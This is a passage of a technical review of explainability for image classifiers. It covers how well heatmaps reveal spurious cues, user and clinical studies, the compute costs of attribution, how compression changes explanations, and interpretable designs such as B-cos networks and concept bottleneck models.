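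The researchers also compared heatmaps from faulty and clean networks on images without the cue, to imitate a user who doesn't know what to look for. They conclude that the heatmaps would not alert that user to a tag or stripes. The test is severe because even a perfect heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image. In practice, someone who inspected enough training images would see the tag.

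*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown false cues. It proposes a measure that applies to all types of explanation.

The user study gives more direct evidence of what people notice. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues. They tested SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV (which measures how strongly predictions depend on a concept the user defines), and influence functions (which rank training images by their effect on a prediction). The table gives median ratings.

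| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject the faulty network. Those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for the clean network, so these explanations may have raised some doubt. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, because participants who were warned but saw no explanation rated the faulty network one point higher than the clean one. Participants rejected the faulty network only when they had both a warning and TCAV, which requires the user to name the concept first.

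Planted cues can also test attention weights. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave text reviews random labels and changed the articles so that "the" marked one class and "a" the other. The classifier was over 97% accurate, but only 8.6% of its attention fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

### Faults in ordinary networks

Explanations have exposed false cues that nobody planted. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) audited a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They listed concepts that should matter for the class "ox", such as curved horns, and compared them with the units that contributed most to "ox" predictions. Some important units matched nothing on the list. The images that activated those units most strongly showed palm trees, watermarks and Indian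 people, all of which often appear in the ox photographs. This is a practical way to find unsuspected cues because the user lists only the expected concepts and then examines the units that match none of them.

They then tested the network with generated images that contained a person, a palm tree, a cart or all three, but no ox. These cues affected the output mainly in combination. With only one cue, the network's "ox" score was lower than for real oxen in over 98% of pairs. With all three, that figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the five highest-scoring classes for more than half the images.

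Dreyer and colleagues report that all 26 other classes they audited relied on false or background cues, such as snow for "shovel". That number depends on which concepts they considered valid and on a method related to LRP for measuring each unit's contribution, so the behavioural test on oxen is stronger evidence.

Researchers used unit labels to find units for rulers, plasters and reddened skin in a VGG-16 trained to recognise melanoma. Earlier research had reported such cues in skin images, so they knew what to look for. Removing 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer only slightly reduced the network's sensitivity to the cues, and adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. The researchers had correctly identified a fault from the labels, but had not found every unit involved. Retraining on images with randomly added rulers, plasters and red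 tints reduced the sensitivity much more than removing units did.

The ox audit also suggests why success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. A planted tag looks much the same each time and can change a prediction on its own, whereas natural cues vary in appearance and may matter only in combination, so each heatmap might look harmless. Some natural cues also overlap with the object or have no obvious name. Natural faults can be easier to recognise in one respect, since a dermatologist would immediately see that a ruler is irrelevant. Neither result shows how often an auditor would miss a natural fault, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary network.

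### Heatmaps in medical and factory work

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions and over-reliance was less clear. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons gained little from heatmaps beyond what the AI's prediction already gave them. The evidence was more favourable for explanations based on similar cases or named concepts. Ud Din and colleagues call the research methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

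In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM heatmaps for 912 CT images had an average IoU of 0.72 with lesions outlined by radiologists, and the heatmap's peak fell on the lesion 91% of the time. With the heatmaps, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% accuracy and read about 25% faster. But they always read each scan without the heatmap first, so seeing it a second time may have helped. The overlap with the outlines shows that the heatmaps located lesions well, but it does not establish why the radiologists improved.

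Two randomised experiments give better evidence. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave every participant an AI score for each image and also gave half of them a heatmap. Siemens factory workers each checked 200 images of circuit boards, making 9,600 assessments in total. Those with heatmaps did better by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0).

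Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays each, making 5,650 assessments. Those who saw only an AI's score had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on images with and without lesions) of 79.1%. Heatmaps raised this to 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The AI by itself reached 82.2%, between the two.

Only seven of the X-rays showed a lesion, so finding one more raises a radiologist's balanced accuracy by 7.1 points. The average gain is roughly equivalent to three radiologists finding two more lesions between them, or to each radiologist raising four fewer false alarms. Neither experiment included uninformative heatmaps for comparison, so the heatmaps may have helped by directing attention to suspicious areas, whether or not they accurately explained the AI.

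The X-ray experiment also provides limited evidence about over-reliance. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI missed two lesions and raised three false alarms. Any conclusion about whether heatmaps help radiologists overrule a mistaken AI therefore depends on five images.

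## What explanations cost to compute and how compression affects them

The factory and X-ray experiments gave people a heatmap for every image. In routine use, that adds computation to each prediction. Developers also often compress a network before deploying it, so an explanation may describe the uncompressed network instead of the one in use.

### Counting passes

A forward pass, one run of the network on one image, is a convenient unit of compute. CAM needs only the forward pass that makes the prediction. Grad-CAM adds a partial backward pass, from the class score to the chosen layer. Integrated gradients need a forward pass and a full backward pass at every step between the baseline and the image. A backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass if it skips the weight gradients, which heatmaps don't need.

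Score-CAM, which Haofan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces Grad-CAM's gradients with extra forward passes. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, multiplies the image by the enlarged map, runs the network on the result, and uses the class score to set that channel's weight. This takes one pass per channel, whereas RISE takes one pass per random mask and often uses several thousand masks.

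For a plain ViT with $L$ blocks, $P$ weights in those blocks, and $T$ tokens of length $D$, a forward pass takes roughly

$$PT + 2LDT^2$$

multiplications. The first term covers the weights, which the network uses once per token, and the second covers attention between all pairs of tokens. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives 17 billion multiplications for ViT-Base and 1.36 trillion for the largest DINOv3. The table multiplies these figures by the number of passes, assuming that both networks have a linear classifier. Costs are in trillions of multiplications per heatmap.

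| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | ViT-Base | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1 | 0 | 0.017 | 1.36 |
| Grad-CAM, last block | 1 | 1, through one block | 0.019 | 1.40 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 1.7 | 136 |
| Score-CAM | 1 + one per channel | 0 | 13 | 5,580 |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,000 | 0 | 70 | 5,450 |

Most methods take about 78 times as much compute on DINOv3 as on ViT-Base. Score-CAM takes over 400 times as much, because each pass takes more compute and it also needs more passes, as DINOv3's tokens have 4,096 entries compared with 768 for ViT-Base.

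Doubling the width and height of the image quadruples the number of patches. A pass then takes 4.5 times as much computation on ViT-Base and 4.0 times as much on DINOv3, where attention is a smaller share of the total. For occlusion, if the covered square stays the same size in pixels, there are also four times as many positions to test, so the computation on ViT-Base rises almost 18-fold. Measured running times follow these increases only loosely, since they also depend on the software and on how many images the hardware processes at once.

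Removal methods can be much cheaper if they remove patches inside the network. Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, run the early blocks of a ViT once and store the result. They then repeatedly keep a random 10% of the patch tokens and run only the remaining blocks. The score of patch $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[p \mid i \text{ kept}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid i \text{ removed}],$$

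where $p$ is the probability of the class that the full network predicted. With removal halfway through the network, 1,000 draws cost about as much as 47 full passes, whereas masking the input 1,000 times costs 1,000. The saving changes what the map means, though. By the middle of the network, other tokens may already hold information from a removed patch.

### The cost of dissection

Network dissection runs once per network, so the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of predictions. Suppose the reference set has 60,000 images, with 1,197 concepts annotated on a grid of 112 by 112 pixels. A direct implementation compares every unit with every concept at every pixel. The table gives estimates for the MLP hidden units of two transformers.

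| | ViT-Base | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 36,864 | 327,680 |
| Multiplications for the forward passes | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Comparisons of units × concepts × pixels | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Storage for all activations, at two bytes each | 0.9 terabytes | 7.7 terabytes |

Software can avoid most of the comparisons, even though they appear more demanding than storage. A unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of the pixels, and each pixel has few labels, so the software can just count the labels inside the mask. The number of concepts then hardly affects the amount of computation. Storage is harder to avoid because each unit's threshold depends on its activations across the whole dataset, although software can estimate the threshold from a sample.

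The 60,000 forward passes would produce only 15 RISE heatmaps with 4,000 masks each, so computation is unlikely to prevent anyone from dissecting a large network. Paying people to check the labels costs far more.

### Training a network to explain another

An amortised explainer is a network trained to produce heatmaps that explain another network. Training it takes a lot of computation, but each heatmap then takes a single pass through the explainer. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) applied this idea to Shapley values, which are especially hard to compute. An image with 196 patches has $2^{196}$ possible subsets of visible patches, far too many to test.

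During training, the software picks a random subset $S$ of an image's patches and runs the original network with only those patches visible, which gives a score $v(S)$. The explainer $g$ sees the whole image and outputs one value per patch. Its values for the patches in $S$ should add up to the score that those patches produce, so training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S} g_i(x)\Big)^2\Big],$$

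where $v(\varnothing)$ is the score with every patch hidden. If the software draws subsets of each size with the right probabilities, the best solution is the Shapley values. As *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) explains, the values for the whole image must also add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, where $N$ is the set of all patches. One way to ensure this is to correct the explainer's output. Suppose an image has four regions and scores 0.9, and a blank image scores 0.1. If the explainer outputs 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the sum is 0.6 when it should be 0.8, so the software adds 0.05 to each value.

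Jethani and colleagues report accurate estimates and a speedup of several orders of magnitude over methods that start from scratch for each image. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) extends the approach to ViTs with a method called ViT Shapley. Wyatt and colleagues explain that ViT Shapley hides patches by blocking attention to them, rather than by placing grey squares in the image.

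Training an explainer saves computation only when many heatmaps are needed. If training takes the equivalent of $C$ passes and a direct method takes $c$ passes per image, the two approaches use equal computation after about $C/c$ images. For example, training on 10,000 images for 100 rounds with 32 subsets per image takes 32 million passes through the original network, not counting the updates to the explainer itself. RISE could produce 8,000 heatmaps with that many passes.

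*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) reduces the cost by training on rough estimates. Suppose each training label is the correct value $\phi(x)$ plus random noise $\varepsilon$ that averages zero for every image. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-\phi(x)-\varepsilon)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-\phi(x))^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

The noise adds a constant that the explainer can't change, so the best explainer is the same as with exact labels. The paper reports substantially less computation and higher accuracy than existing approximations. It also warns that very noisy labels may make training ineffective, and that the computation needed for the labels is hard to predict.

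Even a good explainer only predicts Shapley values, and it may be wrong on images unlike those it trained on. Checking that the values add up to the score won't reveal these errors, because the correction guarantees the right total. A user can check for such errors by calculating Shapley values directly for a sample of images and comparing them with the explainer's predictions. The accuracy lost will vary with the network and the images, so a result from one benchmark is a poor substitute for this comparison.

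### Two possible effects of compression

Compression could make a network harder to explain, so that its heatmaps become less faithful or fewer of its units match a concept. It could also leave the network just as easy to explain but change the evidence it uses. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by their ears and the compressed one recognises them by the grass around them. Both networks can have faithful heatmaps, but a heatmap of the original would mislead anyone using the compressed version.

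Researchers score the compressed network's own explanations to detect a loss of interpretability, and compare explanations from before and after compression to find out whether the old ones still apply. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that common compression methods distorted heatmaps while preserving predictions. It proposed a training penalty that keeps the new heatmaps close to the old ones.

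### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned a ResNet-50 in rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time. They write that they removed the weights with the highest magnitudes, but this is presumably a slip, since this kind of pruning removes the smallest. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network. They then dissected 2,048 units, counting a unit as interpretable if its IoU with a concept exceeded 0.05. Pruning removed connections but no units, so every version had the same number of units to label.

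In all three trained networks, pruning did not reduce interpretability until it also reduced accuracy. The number of interpretable units held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually along with accuracy, which was about one percentage point lower with 10% of the weights left. Concepts for objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear.

The labels were less stable. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those kept their concept. Together, these figures imply that roughly 56% of the original labels still applied. But Frankle and Bau did not retrain an unpruned network from the same early point, so some of these changes may come from retraining rather than pruning.

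*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) included such a control with DeiT-III, a ViT-Base-sized transformer trained on ImageNet. The table compares the original model with an unpruned copy that had extra training and two pruned copies that had the same extra training. Discriminability measures how well the units most important to a class separate it from other classes (0.5 is chance). Deletion gain measures how much better a heatmap does on the deletion test than a random pixel order.

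| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Unit discriminability | Deletion gain | Accuracy kept when 10% of internal activations are replaced by averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 0.853 | 0.18 | 76% |
| Extra training only | 81.6% | 0.773 | 0.18 | 74% |
| 70% of weights pruned | A few points below original | 0.791 | 0.14 | 50% |
| 90% of weights pruned | 61.5% | 0.774 | 0.01 | 2% |

The second row shows that the extra training, rather than pruning, made units less specific to a class, and pruning 70% of the weights slightly reversed this drop. Pruning did reduce the deletion gain. Without the comparison with random pixels, the pruned models would have scored better on the deletion test, because their confidence falls quickly whichever pixels are removed. At 90% pruning, the model is so fragile that a good heatmap scores barely better than a random one.

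Zhang also looked for the smallest set of internal activations that could reproduce the model's decisions about one class. These sets contained 15.0% of all activations in the original model and 15.8% in each of the two pruned models, so pruning did not make the decisions simpler.

Other pruning studies show how much depends on the measure:

- von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet and found no significant relation between the amount of pruning and the automated interpretability score. Networks with extremely low accuracy could still score highly.
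- *Concept-Monitor* (2023) found interpretable units in pruned networks whose remaining weights had been reset to their untrained values. These units responded to simple concepts such as colours.
- Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of a heatmap fell on the object. For two ResNets, the overlap stayed stable or rose as accuracy fell. For ViT-B/32, it generally fell with integrated gradients but stayed stable with attention maps.
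- *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (2023) compared Grad-CAM heatmaps across rounds of pruning. According to Cassano and colleagues, its heatmaps became inconsistent and shifted from objects to the background.

The last two results concern location, so they don't show whether the heatmaps became less faithful.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 32. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) quantised the weights of five CNNs without retraining them. The networks distinguished pizza from steak or motorbikes from bicycles. The table shows the correlation between heatmaps from the original and quantised networks. The last two columns give the faithfulness of Grad-CAM, measured as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

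| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit | Faithfulness, original | Faithfulness, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

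Quantising EfficientNet-B0 changed its heatmaps considerably, but the new ones described the quantised network at least as well as the old ones had described the original. Quantisation had therefore made the old heatmaps out of date without making the network harder to explain. LIME's faithfulness was less stable, falling from 0.43 to 0.34 for VGG19 at 4 bits.

The low LIME correlations may partly reflect LIME's random sampling, which can produce different heatmaps for the same network. Rabbi and colleagues did not measure how much repeated runs varied. Grad-CAM has no such randomness, so changes in its heatmaps must come from the network. Rabbi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kerkouri and colleagues in which EfficientNet-B0 was highly sensitive to a different kind of quantisation, applied during training.

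When quantisation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, the two Grad-CAM heatmaps were usually negatively correlated. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the network had switched to different evidence. But with only two classes, pizza and steak, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so one would expect a negative correlation if each heatmap explained its own network's prediction.

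The study calls the loss of accuracy marginal but gives no figures, and it includes no transformers. *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) claims that heatmaps of quantised networks remain reliable on endoscopy images. Its networks adapted to low precision during training, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Computing new heatmaps for the quantised network being deployed can avoid the problem, but software that runs low-precision networks often can't calculate gradients.

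### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output of a larger one, the teacher. The student has its own units, so the teacher's unit labels do not carry over, but the two networks' heatmaps can still be compared. *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether students use the same evidence as their teachers.

One experiment used photographs of land birds and waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird during training. The teacher had learned to rely on the bird. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, four small students distilled from the teacher in the usual way were right only 20.5% to 27.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The students must have relied heavily on the background, so a heatmap of the teacher would have been misleading about which parts of the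 image they used.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards similar heatmaps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} + \lambda\big(1-\cos(E_T, E_S)\big),$$

where $E_T$ and $E_S$ are the heatmaps of the teacher and student for the class the teacher predicts. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, this raised the students' accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.8%. The improvement is clear, but the students still did worse than chance, so they had not stopped using the background.

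In another experiment, the teacher's training had concentrated its heatmaps on objects, with 75.7% of their total value inside the object's bounding box. The share was 60.1% for an ordinary student and 71.1% for a student trained to match the teacher's heatmaps. These networks have explanations built into their design, so the numbers may differ for standard networks.

In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 under five training settings. The share of the Guided Grad-CAM heatmap on the object fell in every setting, while in some settings ordinary Grad-CAM located objects as well as before or slightly better. These results are weak evidence about what the student learned, because Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight-randomisation test and Czufarow and Babin compared heatmaps with object outlines rather than with the teacher's heatmaps.

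### Removing tokens

Token pruning speeds up a ViT by discarding some patch tokens partway through. Wyatt and colleagues tested whether the same patches matter at different depths. They mapped the score $\Delta_i$ for removal at four depths and calculated the rank correlation between the maps. The correlation averaged 0.90 for a ViT-Base-sized DINOv3 and between 0.75 and 0.91 for six other models, but only 0.28 for SigLIP 2. For DINOv3, keeping only the quarter of patches with the highest scores at the input preserved about 98% of predictions, regardless of pruning depth.

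SigLIP 2 was the only model without a class token or registers. Wyatt and colleagues suspected that it stores information about the whole image in a few outlier patch tokens, which pruning can delete. When they kept a random 10% of tokens from the seventh block onwards, SigLIP 2's prediction stayed the same in only 8.7% of trials. Protecting the five of its 441 tokens with the longest vectors raised this to 36.6%, while protecting five random tokens raised it to only 11.7%. Protecting the five longest also moved the maps onto the object.

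A heatmap for a pruned ViT shouldn't automatically give a discarded patch a score of zero, since the remaining tokens may have absorbed its information. A heatmap of the full network also can't show what happens when an outlier token is removed. Wyatt and colleagues removed tokens at random and did not test the pruning methods used in practice, many of which tend to keep tokens that receive a lot of attention, which may include the outliers. They also leave token merging, which combines similar patches into one token, to later work. After merging, a single score for the combined token does not show which of its patches supplied the evidence.

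## Networks built to be interpretable and their cost in accuracy

Heatmaps and unit labels describe a network after it has been trained, and they can be wrong. The alternative is to design the network so that its explanation is part of the computation. Many researchers expect such a network to be less accurate than an ordinary one, because the design limits what it can compute.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Most of her evidence comes from data with meaningful columns. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to interpret the results and correct the data mattered more. COMPAS, a commercial model with over 130 inputs, predicts re-arrest no better than three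 rules about age and past crimes. Individual pixels have no such meaning, and for computer vision Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

She also argues that high-stakes decisions should not rely on explanations added afterwards. Her reason is that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. That conclusion is too strong, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, a CAM divides GoogLeNet's class score exactly among 49 cells but leaves out everything below the last feature maps. Her example of an incomplete explanation is more persuasive. The heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog.

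### B-cos networks

An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by its weights $w$, which gives $\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x,w)$. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fixed the length of $w$ at 1 and raised the cosine to a power $B$:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\|x\|\,|\cos(x,w)|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\cos(x,w)\big)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,w^\top x.$$

An image of two pixels, $x=(4,3)$, has length 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.8 with this image, so it outputs 4 if $B=1$, 3.2 if $B=2$ and only 0.54 if $B=10$. A unit with weights (0.8, 0.6) points in the same direction as the image and outputs 5 for any $B$. Only units whose weights resemble the input can respond strongly, so training the network to give the right class a high score pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

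For a given image, each cosine is just a number. Every layer then amounts to multiplication by a matrix, and the matrices multiply into one:

$$f(x)=W(x)\,x.$$

Suppose a B-cos network with $B=2$ receives two pixels with values 4 and 3. First-layer units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) output 3.2 and 1.8, and a second-layer unit with weights (0.8, 0.6) turns these into 3.61. Multiplying the two layers' input-dependent weight matrices gives the pixels overall weights of about 0.63 and 0.36. The network's own heatmap shows the pixels' resulting contributions, 2.54 and 1.07, which add up to the output of 3.61.

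Like B-cos networks, ReLU networks reduce to a linear map for each image, plus a constant from their bias terms, but people can rarely make sense of that map. B-cos CNNs have no bias terms, so the pixels' contributions add up to the whole output. They also represent each pixel with six colour values, the usual three and one minus each of them, so a black pixel can contribute to the score, which it can't do in integrated gradients with a black baseline.

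An exact sum doesn't show how the output would change if the image changed. In the example, the first unit gives the second pixel a contribution of zero because its weight there is zero. But setting that pixel to zero raises the unit's output from 3.2 to 4, since the image now points in the same direction as the weights. The heatmap doesn't show this because it is computed with the cosine held fixed. *SIC* (2025), which uses B-cos explanations in another interpretable design, acknowledges that $W(x)$ is constant only for the image being explained. Finding out what happens when a region changes therefore still requires changing it and running the network.

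*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) found that some B-cos networks used the edges of the image to raise the score of every class, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. Their heatmaps faithfully highlighted the edges, but this made them hard to read. The researchers changed the training targets so that wrong classes no longer needed strongly negative scores, and the evidence then came from the objects.

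The same work extended the design to ViTs. Attention already fits the design because, given the attention weights, its output is a weighted sum of value vectors. But position embeddings contribute to the score without belonging to any pixel, so the heatmap of a B-cos ViT is not quite complete.

### Accuracy of B-cos networks, and converting existing ones

In 2022, Böhle and colleagues found that B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size, though they expected better software to reduce the difference. Having to train from scratch is a larger obstacle for anyone who wants to use an existing model. In *B-cosification* (2024), Arya, Rao and colleagues therefore started from pretrained weights. They rewrote the first layer to accept six colour values without changing its output, set $B$ to 2, deleted the bias terms and trained for another 90 epochs.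 Averaged over twelve architectures, the converted networks were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch and reached those networks' final accuracy about five times faster.

The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. In the last column, ordinary networks received the same extra training as the converted ones.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Ordinary, extra training |
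|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-50, stronger weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| ViT-Small | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| ViT-Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| ViT-Large | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 75.7% |

Arya and colleagues emphasise that converted networks often outperform the originals, but the last column is the fairer comparison because it controls for the extra training. There, the ordinary network was more accurate on ten of the twelve architectures, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. In the second row, the stronger ResNet-50 lost 3.6 points after conversion, but an ordinary copy lost 3.2 points from the same extra training, so the training recipe caused most of the drop.

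The loss in accuracy also depends on small design choices. The converted ViTs in the table do not rescale their weights to length 1. Arya and colleagues also tried six ViTs with rescaling, and three of them beat the equally trained ordinary networks by 1.1 points each. On ImageNet, B-cos networks therefore lose so little accuracy that such details can turn the loss into a gain.

The heatmaps were tested on grids of images from different classes by measuring how much of the positive evidence for a class fell on the right image. With nine images, the converted ResNet-50 scored 92%, while the linear map of the ordinary network scored 25%. This is a better test than comparing a heatmap with a box around an object, because the other eight images should not support the class. However, it still tests only location, and Grad-CAM also does well on it with coarser maps.

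Converting a foundation model reduced accuracy more. Arya and colleagues trained a B-cos version of CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder to reproduce the original's image vectors. With ImageNet photographs as training data, accuracy without task-specific training fell only from 60% to 59% on ImageNet, but it fell from 54% to 37% on car models and from 35% to 21% on traffic signs, so testing on ImageNet alone would have missed most of the loss. With about three million captioned web images as training data instead, ImageNet accuracy was 52%.

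The converted CLIP's sharp heatmaps explain a different quantity from the one it uses for classification. They came from giving more weight to locations that matched the text prompt. Explaining the image vector that CLIP does use for classification gave diffuse maps.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond the heatmaps of earlier B-cos networks by inserting an SAE into B-cos CNNs and ViTs. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so whatever the SAE discards cannot affect the prediction. Reconstruction error, which leaves a gap in the explanation of an ordinary network, can therefore reduce accuracy here, although FaCT describes its ImageNet performance as competitive. Each class score is a sum of contributions from SAE features, and each feature's activation is a sum over pixels. In one photograph, a feature for yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus"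 score. The design does not guarantee that people will recognise the features, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran a user study, in which participants found them more interpretable than those of earlier methods.

*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applied the design to models that generate images from text, so it is not limited to classifiers.

### Concept bottleneck models

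A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts named concepts first and then computes the class from them. In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025),

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c),$$

where $g$ turns the image into concept scores and $f$ turns the scores into a class. For a bird, $g$ might output 0.9 for "striped breast" and 0.1 for "red beak". If $f$ is linear, each concept's contribution is its score times a weight. A user who sees that the breast is plain can change 0.9 to 0 and get a new prediction.

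*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits $f$ on the correct concept labels, sequential training fits it on the scores from an already trained $g$, and joint training fits both parts at once.

Joint and sequential training can cause information leakage, in which a concept score carries information that its name does not cover. Suppose a model must distinguish cats from dogs, and its only concept is "whiskers". Every animal in the dataset has whiskers, so the true concept is useless for the task. But if $g$ outputs 0.9 for cats and 0.8 for dogs, $f$ can separate them perfectly. The explanation would then attribute the prediction "cat" to whiskers, which is false. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

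$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

meaning that the predicted concept $\hat C_i$ carries more information about the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does. In the example, with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the predicted concept carries one bit and the true concept none.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the leak in this example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls models that do this hard concept bottlenecks. However, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage persists with binary concepts. For instance, $g$ could wrongly score dogs as having no whiskers, and the mistake would help $f$.

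Early concept bottleneck models needed people to annotate concepts in every training image. Newer ones use a language model to list concepts for each class, and CLIP or a similar model to score images against them. This removes most of the human work, but *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lists can include concepts that images can't show, such as "spicy" or "loud". It also cites a 2023 finding that random words can give similar accuracy to real concepts.

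Random words can work as concept names because the concept scores can preserve everything the backbone, the network that processes the image, outputs. Suppose the backbone outputs 512 numbers and each concept score is a weighted sum of them. With 512 concepts whose weights are linearly independent, the final layer can recover all 512 numbers, so the "bottleneck" removes nothing and the names make no difference to the prediction. Limiting each prediction to a few concepts makes this recovery much harder. De Santis and colleagues report that concept bottleneck models substantially underperform ordinary networks once researchers control leakage in this way.

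Their own method takes its concepts from the network itself by training an SAE on the backbone's output. GPT-4.1 names each SAE feature from ten images that activate it and ten that do not. A multimodal language model then labels each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and a new concept layer learns from these labels. With the same limit on the number of concepts, the resulting models were more accurate than earlier CBMs.

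The backbone stays frozen, so most of the extra work is annotation. With 25 images per request, one concept takes up to 40 requests. An SAE with four times as many features as ResNet-50 has final channels could need almost 330,000 requests before dead and duplicate features are removed. De Santis and colleagues avoided larger SAEs for this reason. Even without leakage, the explanation covers only the step from concept scores to prediction. If the score for "striped breast" responds to reeds in the background, inspecting the final layer won't reveal it, so someone has to test that concept like any other unit label.

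Leakage scores can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as the excess information that predicted concepts carried about the class. An ordinary CBM scored 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of one number, scored 0.098. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts do not explain the prediction. The figures come from a single training run, so the difference between the first two designs is less certain than the flaw in ECBM.

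### Prototype networks

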